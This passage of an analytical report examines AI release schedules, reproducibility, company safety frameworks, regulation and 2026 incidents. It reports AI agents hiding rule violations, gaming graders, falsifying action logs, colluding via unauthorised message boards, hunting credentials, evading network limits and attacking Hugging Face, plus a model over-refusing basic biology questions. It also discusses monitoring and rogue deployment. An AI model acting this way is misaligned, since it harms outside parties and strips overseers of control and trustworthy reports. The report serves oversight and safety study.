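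One concern about research on closed models is whether anyone can repeat the experiments. A total of 20,575 papers used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, 71.6% of those papers relied on at least one deprecated model, meaning one that its owner had retired or scheduled for retirement. For 34.3%, at least one of the closed models they used had already been shut down, and for 1,348 papers, or about 7%, all of them had. The number of papers that relied on deprecated models nearly tripled between late 2025 and mid-2026.

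The 71.6% figure is less serious than it sounds, because a deprecated model may still work for months and a paper may have used the missing model only for a minor comparison. But Dong and colleagues regard their figures as minimums, because they could not match every model to an official retirement date. They also cite an attempt to reproduce 85 studies that relied on OpenAI's models. None was fully reproducible, partly because some models were no longer available.

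Even while a model remains available, other researchers may not know which version to use. Only 14% of the mentions of closed models in Dong and colleagues' sample named an exact snapshot. Because OpenAI kept updating GPT-4o under the same name, "GPT-4o" alone could refer to any of several versions with noticeably different behaviour.

Better records make a study easier to repeat, but only while its models are still available. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) makes this point about medicine, where a study can report the model's name, version, access date and prompts and still become impossible to repeat. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) describes an extreme case, a study whose measurements ended on 11 June 2026. The first models became unavailable five days later. By 17 August, ten of the fifteen models named in the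 study were gone, and nobody could run it again as designed.

The models' raw outputs from that study still existed, so others could check its analysis. Researchers can also test the same idea on a different model, which is often more informative than repeating the original experiment. A finding about how training produces deception should show up in other models trained the same way. But testing a model's successor doesn't check a finding about how often the original model lies.

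Losing access to old models especially hinders research when methods are improving. Anthropic used newer tools to find previously missed faults in older models, but outside researchers can do the same only while they have access. They can apply to Anthropic for access to retired models, but this helps only those the company accepts. Keeping every model available to everyone would be expensive, and the cost would rise with each new release.

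Models with published weights avoid the problem, since researchers can keep their own copies. More than half of the papers since 2023 in Dong and colleagues' sample used at least one. But researchers mostly chose small models, and those with seven or eight billion parameters made up 44% of the mentions with a known model size. Small models are fine for many experiments on training, but they are poor substitutes for studying behaviour that appears mainly in the most capable models, which seems to include recognising tests.

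### What product revenue makes possible

Some alignment research has to be done at a company that builds leading models. In *The Checklist*, Bowman, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argues that the company's safety work depends largely on its access to frontier technology, and that Anthropic would lose most of its opportunity to contribute if it ran out of computing power or missed an important technical advance. He therefore places staying close to the frontier at or near the top of Anthropic's current priorities, subject to safety constraints that could be very demanding.

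OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour support his argument, since the forecasts required recent private conversations and unreleased models, which no university has. In Strauss and colleagues' data, safety and reliability also made up a larger share of companies' generative AI papers than of universities' (16% against 12%). That comparison uses a broad definition of safety and doesn't measure spending, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that commercial work simply displaces safety research.

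*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a leading company can influence others. Other companies can adopt a safety method once Anthropic has published it, and Amodei thinks they feel more pressure to match a leading company than one further behind. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, and that Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly. The argument also depends on companies publishing their methods, and competition gives them reasons not to.

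Alignment research does not require a company to release a new flagship model every two months. The company needs a capable model to study and revenue to pay for computing power, but it could have both while releasing less often, provided its customers did not leave. How much revenue it would lose is uncertain. Bowman's argument therefore does more to explain why safety researchers work at companies that sell AI than to justify any particular release schedule.

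Delaney and colleagues point out that university researchers can improve interpretability methods without the largest models. They suggest that research on model organisms, safety by design and interactions between AI systems may progress slowly unless governments, philanthropists or academics support it. Outside funders can pay for long projects that help no product, but projects that need a current frontier model still need a company's permission.

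## What must be tested and published, and by when

Companies do some safety work because their own safety framework, a law or a government order requires it. Each such rule needs a trigger, the event that makes the work due, and the trigger largely determines how closely that work follows the release schedule.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies. Nine define capability levels that require stronger safeguards, nine specify when or how often the company will test its models, and eight set conditions for halting development.

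### Releases, thresholds, milestones and dates

A release is the easiest trigger for outsiders to check because it is public. But a company can partly control what counts as a release by calling a launch a preview or an experiment, or by treating a new version as an update. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers every frontier model the company plans to release, but covers an incremental update only if the model's abilities have grown unexpectedly. A rule like this could easily fail to cover the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, since that update changed the model's behavior more than its abilities.

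A capability threshold applies whatever the company calls the model. OpenAI tracks capabilities in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model with "High" ability in one of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model with "Critical" ability also needs them during development. OpenAI reserves the framework for harms as severe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so a model can become less honest without getting closer to a threshold.

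The company bound by a threshold usually also defines and measures it. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research twice between February and July 2026, and admits in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July wording, a model does not cross the threshold if its help merely offsets a slowdown in research from other causes. That makes sense if the worry is runaway acceleration, but a company could then depend heavily on AI for its research and still be below the threshold.

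Some thresholds also take effect late. OpenAI has two tests for Critical self-improvement. One is met when AI cuts the time needed for a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024, for example to four weeks, and sustains that pace for several months. If "several" means three, OpenAI would have built about three more generations by then. The other test, an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists, could be met sooner.

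A training milestone can trigger mandatory tests before anyone plans a launch. Anthropic's 2024 policy required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of the training method. In an example from the current policy, computing power and efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes ln 4 / ln 9 = 0.63 years, or about seven and a half months. A company that released a flagship every 60 days would release almost four in that time. Post-training and better tools can make a model more capable with little extra computing power, so Anthropic also required an assessment after six months of such improvements.

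A company cannot avoid a calendar deadline by renaming a model, but frequent deadlines can make the tests worse. Anthropic's original policy set a three-month interval for testing these improvements. In October 2024, the company disclosed that its latest tests had finished three days late and that the extra time had made them better (Anthropic, 2026). It extended the interval to six months because, it said, the shorter one had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over more thorough testing and better methods. This is direct evidence that a fast schedule can crowd out research on testing, although Anthropic also had an interest in a looser rule.

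OpenAI adapted its tests to its release schedule. In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, the company said it could now release better models "more often than ever" and therefore needed tests that could keep up. Every covered model goes through automated tests. If the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of senior staff, wants more evidence, slower work follows, such as laboratory studies and testing by human experts.

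### Three frameworks compared

The table compares the latest published versions known for the three companies, including Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Main trigger | A calendar date, or a release that is significantly more capable | A new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold | The first external deployment of a new frontier model |
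| Minor updates | Wait for the next risk report | Covered if capability rises unexpectedly | Full assessment only if new abilities could undermine the earlier conclusion |
| Internal models | Analysis within 30 days of finding significantly greater risk | Covers agents that substantially advance capability | Safeguards for high-risk internal use at certain levels of research ability |
| Less careful rivals | No promise to delay | May lower its safeguards, on conditions | May treat its own added risk as low |

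Google DeepMind's framework sets "alert thresholds", which are meant to flag a model that could reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. For example, if a model's score on a test rises by 2 points a month and the next assessment is six months away, the alert threshold has to be at least 12 points below the dangerous score. If progress speeds up, Google DeepMind can widen this margin or test more often.

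The company also checks for large changes in ability after each round of post-training. But it may skip the full assessment for a low-risk external deployment, such as a release to a few trusted testers, if the responsible internal body accepts the remaining risk. This exception helps outside evaluators, who need the model before its tests are finished.

None of the three frameworks has a trigger for alignment problems as clear as its triggers for dangerous abilities. OpenAI's comes closest, because it requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model with High cybersecurity ability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published when version 2 came out, welcomes this attention to internal use but objects that OpenAI never says how sure it must be that a safeguard works. Without such a standard, the company decides shortly before a launch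 what counts as "adequate".

### Astra reaches the Critical level

OpenAI's highest threshold, Critical, had its first real test in August 2026. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in the unreleased GPT-6 Astra, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model at this level can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets.

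The framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified safeguards good enough for the Critical level. OpenAI announced narrower measures. It paused internal activities with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, isolated its test environments, and extended monitoring to all of the model's work as an agent, including during training and evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes this as slowing development until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI could argue that it had not yet confirmed the model was Critical and that it was specifying the safeguards as it went, but a reader of the framework would probably have expected a more complete halt.

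OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached this level. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was still rewriting the framework on 18 August. The new monitoring added about 20% computing overhead. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, and the company released the model two days later.

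The threshold led OpenAI to tighten its security before the launch and tell the public about the danger 27 days in advance, which a rule triggered only by release would not have required. The threshold's weakness was that OpenAI had not defined the hardest safeguards until it had a model that needed them, so staff had to decide what was safe enough while a flagship model was awaiting commercial release.

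### Risk reports on their own schedule

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced much of that commitment with a duty to explain. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, whether or not it releases a model.

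The report also covers some internal models. It must describe the models' capabilities, behavior and safeguards, assess the overall risk, and explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, if they justify going ahead partly on the grounds that other companies would create risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, must also approve the report.

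Separating the report from the launch gives its writers more time and lets them consider several models together, but a model can be on sale for months before a report covers it. Version 3.0 dealt with the most serious cases by requiring an extra discussion whenever Anthropic released a model "significantly more capable" than those in the latest report.

Anthropic first applied this rule to Mythos Preview. In the model's system card, Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It judged that the model could not yet compress two years of AI progress into one, but it was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model. The company also published a separate update on the risk of misalignment. The rule produced a substantial analysis on launch day, but Anthropic itself decides which models count as significantly more capable.

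A later change made the rule easier to satisfy. Version 3.0 compared a new model with the best model in the risk report, while the current version compares it with every model whose risks Anthropic has already analysed in public, including in a system card. Suppose a gain of 5 points counts as significant and each new model gains 3 (the numbers are invented). Under version 3.0, Anthropic would have to discuss the second model after a report, because it would be 6 points ahead of the best model in that report. Under the current version, if the first model's system card analysed its risks, the second model is only 3 points ahead and needs no extra discussion. A series of small gains could then add up to a large one without triggering the rule, and the total would be covered only in the next regular report.

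Since July 2026, a report may also describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic explained that this would help it be thorough without adding very recent changes at short notice. Launches had thus affected even a document meant to be independent of them. Anthropic's launches over the past year were 27 days apart on average, so a report that uses the full 30 days will typically leave out the newest release.

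For models used only inside the company, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. The model may already have been in use for some time before Anthropic makes that determination.

Anthropic published five versions of the framework between 24 February and 8 July 2026, or about one every 34 days. Most of the changes were small, and some made the policy stricter. In April, for instance, the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request an outside review of a risk report. But an employee or customer who wants to know which promises apply to a particular model has to check which version was in force at the time.

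Critics had a larger complaint, which Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*: the February rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change published the same day as the new policy, replies that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments, particularly if other developers did not make similar ones. Both points are correct. A promise a company can withdraw still influences people, and those who joined or supported Anthropic because of the old policy have reason to feel misled. But a detailed report that appears on time can be more useful to outsiders than a strict promise the company abandons under pressure.

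### What companies may do when rivals are less careful

All three frameworks take account of competitors, OpenAI's most explicitly. OpenAI writes that if another developer releases a system with High or Critical ability and weaker safeguards, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI must announce it, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would even consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. That is a fair reading of the clause, but the conditions would prevent OpenAI from simply matching the rival's safeguards.

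Google DeepMind considers rivals' models when it decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. It reasons that if similar models are already available with few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". If every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest, even if each of the others can truthfully report that it added little risk.

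Anthropic's policy lists three situations:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It promises: "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed to achieve this".
- If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will match or exceed them, and delay until it can.
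- If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but "will not necessarily delay".

The list does not cover a close race against rivals with weak safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but does not promise to. It argues that if careful companies stop alone, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic's firmest promise applies only while the company is well ahead, so caution depends on the size of the lead, as in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues. By late November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were almost level.

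These clauses would be less worrying if companies could easily verify what their rivals were doing. OpenAI requires rigorous confirmation before it adjusts, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies. Better disclosure would therefore help companies as well as the public. Most disclosure now comes through system cards.

### Late cards, missing cards and launch-day cards

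Companies have sometimes published the card well after the model, or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in March 2025 and published a short card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a card about six weeks later. Google's "experimental" label and OpenAI's frontier argument show how much the publication of a card depends on who decides what counts as a release.

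| Model | Release | System or model card |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 87 days later |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | About three weeks later |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About six weeks later |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 (limited release) | Same day |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | Same day |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Same day, with later additions |

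The 2026 cases are better. Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a system card without a general release. OpenAI published its card for Astra on launch day. On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) added results from updated alignment tests, and a week later it added an appendix about "dots", always-on agents powered by the same model. Updating the card is sensible because a model may behave differently when it runs continuously, but the additions also show that a launch-day card can become incomplete within weeks. Three models from two companies do not establish that every developer now publishes on time.

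A card published on launch day lets outsiders compare the tests a company ran with those its framework requires. They can check whether the model scores worse than the last one on a measure of honesty, rerun public benchmarks and look for faults the company has described. The card also records the company's claims before users start to find problems. Small errors are found quickly. Anthropic, for example, corrected the Mythos Preview card the day after publication, partly because it had attributed a quotation from Opus 4.6 to the new model.

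But outsiders cannot use the card to influence the decision to launch, because the company has already made it. They also cannot check results from private tests, internal use or unreleased snapshots. At two minutes a page, the 244-page card for Opus 4.8 takes more than eight hours to read, and customers are already using the model during that time. Publishing the main findings two weeks earlier would give researchers a chance to object, though it would also alert rivals to the release.

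### Europe, California and New York

Three sets of laws now require some of these practices. In the European Union, the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the law set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission can enforce them. For models already on the market when the rules began, companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will, so this duty can start during training.

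Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice, which also contains the 20-business-day norm for outside testers, agree to give the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards by the time they put the model on the market. A company acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim one. The public does not necessarily see the report.

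Frequent releases weaken one of the code's later deadlines. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company complies with the law, OpenAI checks every six months whether to update the reports for its most capable models. It will not consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. If flagships come out every 60 days and the check falls at a random point between them, this exemption applies about half the time. After six months, about three newer flagships will usually have replaced the model, so it may no longer be among the most capable models, which the check covers. Each successor needs its own report, which reduces the problem, but customers may still be using the older model.

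California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including operations used for later modifications, so a company cannot avoid it just by saying that a model is not at the frontier. A delay like Grok 4's would now risk breaking the law if the model were covered.

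SB 53 also requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, according to the passage quoted by METR. A company that ignores its own framework can therefore break the law, but it may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. This is one of the few legal duties that do not depend on a release, but the public does not receive the summaries.

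New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, but it requires companies to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for incidents that pose no imminent danger to life.

The penalties vary greatly, starting with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. If a late flagship cost Anthropic $2.2 million a day, as in the earlier example, a single fine would cost less than half a day's delay. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its annual worldwide revenue, which would be about $2.4 billion at Anthropic's current sales rate. A fine of that size could easily exceed the gain from launching a few weeks early. But a company can comply with most of these duties by publishing an honest report on time, even if it had only a few days to test the model.

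### The Fable and GPT-5.6 restrictions of June 2026

The US government intervened much more directly in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and three days later the Commerce Department ordered it to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring its Fable and Mythos models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order covered access by any foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic then cut off all customers, presumably because it could not reliably tell which users were American.

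The order's legal basis was export control law, which lets the department tell one company in an "is-informed" letter that a particular item needs a licence, without first passing a general rule. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known American use of export controls for this purpose. The firm reports that, according to Anthropic, the government was worried about a way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for some cybersecurity tasks, such as finding software flaws. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written evidence.

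The restrictions lasted 18 days. Anthropic added new safeguards, and on 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick citing a new evaluation of the "diversion risks", the risk that the models would reach people who should not have them. Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July. Some users then complained that it refused basic biology questions and handled fewer coding tasks than before.

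Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The request applied to one company and one launch. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, nine days after the controls on Anthropic's models ended.

The June order could stop sales of a model already on the market, which no system card can do. But Anthropic had no published standard to meet before the launch or during the ban, so it could not have planned its tests around one. The order also concerned misuse, and Anthropic resolved it in less than three weeks by strengthening the safeguards around the model. If a government found a serious alignment fault, it might have to keep the model off the market for much longer, because the company would first have to find the cause and retrain the model.

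## Models in use inside the company before release

A capable model acts on real computers before release, while engineers train it, testers examine it and staff use it. An order to stop selling a model, like the one Anthropic received in June 2026, cannot undo harm the model did during that time. Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that some forms of misalignment, namely known faults and faults that show up only in particular situations, were less likely to cause a catastrophe through customers' use than through the company's own use.

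The AI agents a company uses internally often work close to its most sensitive systems, including the code that trains new models and the software that monitors existing ones. Staff get each model first, before anyone has much experience with it. They may use it to build its successor, so a fault could affect later models. When a company tests a model's hacking ability, it often switches off safeguards that customers' versions have.

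General release is still a sensible time to test for misuse, because most criminals could not get hold of the model earlier, but it can be too late to test for misalignment.

### Mythos Preview after its 24-hour review

Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic let staff use a model snapshot as soon as its tests during training suggested the model was ready. Mythos Preview improved so much in training that the company added a 24-hour alignment review. During the review, only a small group could use the model, and nobody could run it as an agent in the company's internal tools.

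The testers found no coherent misaligned goals. The model refused to steal its own weights, even under pressure. But it sometimes reported steps it had not carried out, and it was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without a monitor noticing. The testers recommended going ahead with wide internal use, which began on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic then observed a few dozen significant incidents. Nearly all of them, including all the worst, involved versions earlier than the one its partners received in April. One version published internal technical material on the open web against the user's wishes. When a researcher asked another version to stop one evaluation, it stopped every similar evaluation that anyone was running, despite specific warnings to be careful. Other versions searched for passwords and other credentials, and several times got into resources that Anthropic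 had deliberately kept from them.

In rare cases a version broke a rule and then hid the violation. One found the exact answer to a question by a forbidden method, and reasoned that the answer it submitted should not look too accurate. Anthropic believes that these versions were taking reckless shortcuts on users' tasks, not pursuing hidden goals. That seems right on the published evidence, but the cover-ups were not innocent mistakes, since interpretability tools showed internal activity associated with concealment during them.

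The company admitted that it had not known how risky these versions were when it first let staff use them. Its automated audits missed the problem partly because they are poor at simulating long sessions on networked computers, where the incidents happened. The small group of testers also could not use the model in as many ways as the whole staff later did.

Cover-ups were also rare, occurring in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions during internal testing. If the reviewers had replayed a hypothetical 10,000 interactions, they would have had less than a 10% chance of including a cover-up.

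During training, the model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes. In about 0.01% of episodes, it succeeded and used the access to take a shortcut on its task. Anthropic had noticed loosely similar cheating before internal use began, but could not tell whether it would carry over to real work.

The comparison with older models was also misleading. On every test of a model's tendencies, all the versions of Mythos Preview that Anthropic used looked safer than Opus 4.6. The extra danger came from the model's capabilities and the amount of work staff gave it. If a new model misbehaves half as often per task as the old one, but staff give it twice as much work and each incident does five times as much damage, the expected harm is five times as high, even though the model is better aligned.

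Anthropic retrained the model and added tests for destructive actions to its audit. It also connected the audit to real tools on isolated computers, sometimes with copies of the company's own code. The final version still took reckless shortcuts when little was at stake, but Anthropic did not see it repeat the severe misbehaviour or the deception.

Internal use therefore exposed faults that the audits had missed, and it did so before most outside partners had the model. But Anthropic had given the model wide access before understanding the risk, and much of its monitoring reviewed the model's actions only afterward. Restricting the model's permissions for the first few weeks would have kept much of the benefit with less danger.

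### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents did more serious harm in July 2026, when a test made up of hacking exercises turned into an attack on another company. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

OpenAI began the exercises on 7 July and ran tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. An estimated 30% to 40% of the exercises were impossible. Agents given an impossible exercise began looking for ways to fool the automatic grader, and some of them found a way to leave each other messages. About 1,200 agents eventually used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. They assigned tasks, and some agents risked failing their own exercises to gather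 information for the group.

About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, where they hoped to find out how the grader worked. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, more than 90% quickly took part, although they recognised that it was outside their assigned task. Agents also learned to falsify records of their own actions, and did so in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined. The cases the investigators found were small trials, and the agents' stated aim was to deceive the grader rather than people. The agents were worried about a check that OpenAI had not switched on.

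KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its testing. OpenAI's monitoring therefore failed to protect a company that had no part in the test.

About 95% of the attacking agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to put into production, so a rule requiring tests before release might never have applied to it. Most of the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public on 9 July, two days before the main attack. OpenAI had turned off Sol's safeguards against hacking for the exercises, so the incident doesn't show that the public version would have done the same.

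The investigation gives a much better account of what the agents did than of why training had produced agents willing to do it. The second question was outside its scope, as was the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI had deactivated the research model, so the investigators could not experiment on it, and OpenAI redacted some details of how it had trained the model. There was far too much material to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. They caught Sol making errors. Some of the agents were copies of Sol, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them about the agents.

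According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. That access would matter most for alignment, because a company that knows only how its agents escaped can fix the test environment and still train the next model the same way.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and deceiving people about its safety practices. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change those practices and give up any profits from them. The suit covers how OpenAI developed and tested its models and what it told users.

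Bonta also blamed the pace of development. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) quotes him calling the attack one of 80 known incidents and the predictable result of a culture that puts "growth and rapid model development" ahead of safety. The published investigation cannot settle these allegations because it did not assess the safeguards. There is also no good evidence that a launch date caused the attack, since most of the agents ran on a model that had no launch date. A company in a hurry could still neglect the security of its research models, but Bonta would have to show that this happened at OpenAI.

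OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. Anthropic's record supports the factual part of that reply. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models online.

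One of the four cases involved an early version of Opus 4.6, in January 2026. Anthropic found it only in August, six months after the model launched, while collecting transcripts to give to METR. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed it. The company then searched roughly 481 million and found no other case as serious. The launch assessment of Opus 4.6 therefore lacked important evidence about the model. A few more days of testing would not have supplied it, because Anthropic already had the transcript but had not found it.

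*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) discusses the four accidents together with a case at the UK AI Security Institute, where testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions. Anthropic blamed weak operational security, but also motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, which are both alignment faults. Better isolation would have prevented the four accidents without correcting either alignment fault.

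### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

Anthropic's August risk report covered its models as of 15 July, including an unreleased "Model 2" that was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. The company raised its misalignment risk rating from very low to low.

Jurkovic and colleagues, reviewing that part of the report for METR in October, also thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put much less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. They worked only from Anthropic's report, so their review is better evidence about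 the report's argument than about the models.

METR had applied similar reasoning to other companies. According to a summary by URIBurner (2026), it assessed agents in use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. METR thought the agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning copies of a model running without the company's permission, but could not have made the deployment hard to shut down. The assessment did not cover less direct ways AI might undermine human control.

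A conclusion that a model is safe because it isn't good enough at hacking or deception does not last long when companies keep building more capable models, since the next one may be good enough. If the model is safe because its training worked, there is some reason to expect the same training to work on the next one. In the report, Anthropic listed as a limitation that its models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believed.

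### The gap between internal and public models

Postponing a public release may not reduce the danger if much of it arises inside the company. In *Beware delaying public deployment*, Eli Lifland thinks a delay could increase it. He tentatively advises companies not to delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use.

His argument starts with a company that uses one model to do the research for a stronger one. If the first model has bad goals and does most of the work unsupervised, it can give those goals to its successor. By the time the successor is ready for release, it may be able to fool the testers or influence the people deciding whether to release it. It may also be so useful that competition pushes the company to release it anyway. A check before the first model starts doing research could prevent this, but by the successor's launch it is probably too late.

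The gap between internal and public models depends on the pace of development as well as the release delay. Suppose a company finishes a new flagship model every 60 days and holds each one back for 120. The public is then two generations behind. If AI research assistance cuts the interval between models to 30 days, the same delay leaves the public four generations behind.

The argument is strongest for models that can do most AI research themselves, which no model could do in mid-2026. For weaker models, the case for early release depends more on its benefits to outside researchers and the public.

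The risk of misuse weighs against those benefits. Lifland accepts that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term. He thinks the effect over one to five years is unclear, because early release also helps defenders and shows people the dangers. He suspects that delay does harm in the longer run, since a large jump in public capability could catch society unprepared.

His main example, Mythos Preview, is a hard case for his view. When he wrote, staff had been using it for four months without a general release, and he thought Anthropic should have released it soon after training. But Anthropic was withholding it because of its hacking ability, and a limited release gave defenders time to repair software before attackers had the same help. A delay with a definite purpose like that can be worth a wider gap between internal and public models, but an open-ended delay is harder to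 justify because the gap grows while the benefit to defenders shrinks.

Public models also help competitors, which reduces the leader's advantage. Lifland worries about one company or a small group gaining extreme power, so he sees a smaller lead as partly good. But in the race model described earlier, a leader with a smaller lead chooses less safety. Companies could also restrict the use of public models for AI research, as Anthropic tried to do with Fable 5.

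Internal use also helps companies find faults, as the Mythos Preview incidents show. Staff can report odd behaviour to the people who trained the model, and the company can withdraw it in an afternoon. Lifland gives this some weight, but would prefer companies to try models in lower-stakes work before using them for AI research. If a model is close to automating that research, he would even have the company release it to the public first.

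That order would let a company keep most of what it learns from internal use. Employees could use a new model for ordinary work, with few permissions, while a different group kept it away from anything that trains its successor. Anthropic later experimented with a 14-day waiting period, which briefly separates the two kinds of use in the same way. However, a company doing this would fall behind rivals that put their best models to work on research immediately.

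Lifland is wary of stricter liability for similar reasons. He fears it would delay public release without affecting internal use, because internal use does no direct harm to outsiders. The attack on Hugging Face weakens that objection, since a model in testing harmed an outside company and California is now trying to hold the model's developer responsible.

### Testing during training

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research says outside testing should begin while a model is still in training. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he wrote in a post quoted by Axios. He argued that a capable misaligned model will already do damage in training or in the company's own tests.

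The 2026 incidents support him. OpenAI has said its agents were using unauthorised message boards during training from May, more than a month before the attack on Hugging Face. A model first gained administrator access to the software behind the main board on 26 June. Wijk and colleagues did not examine how quickly OpenAI noticed or responded to these events, so their work does not show that anyone ignored a warning. But testers who arrived only before a launch would have missed both events. At Anthropic, Mythos Preview got online during training by the same method it later used when an auditing model asked it to escape from an isolated computer.

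Earlier testing could also make better use of outsiders' time. Suppose post-training lasts ten weeks and an outside team spends two working days a week on the latest snapshot. The team would get 20 working days, which is appropriate for most tests under the EU's code, without postponing the launch. Engineers would also learn about a fault while they could still change the training, instead of having to choose between patching the model and delaying its release.

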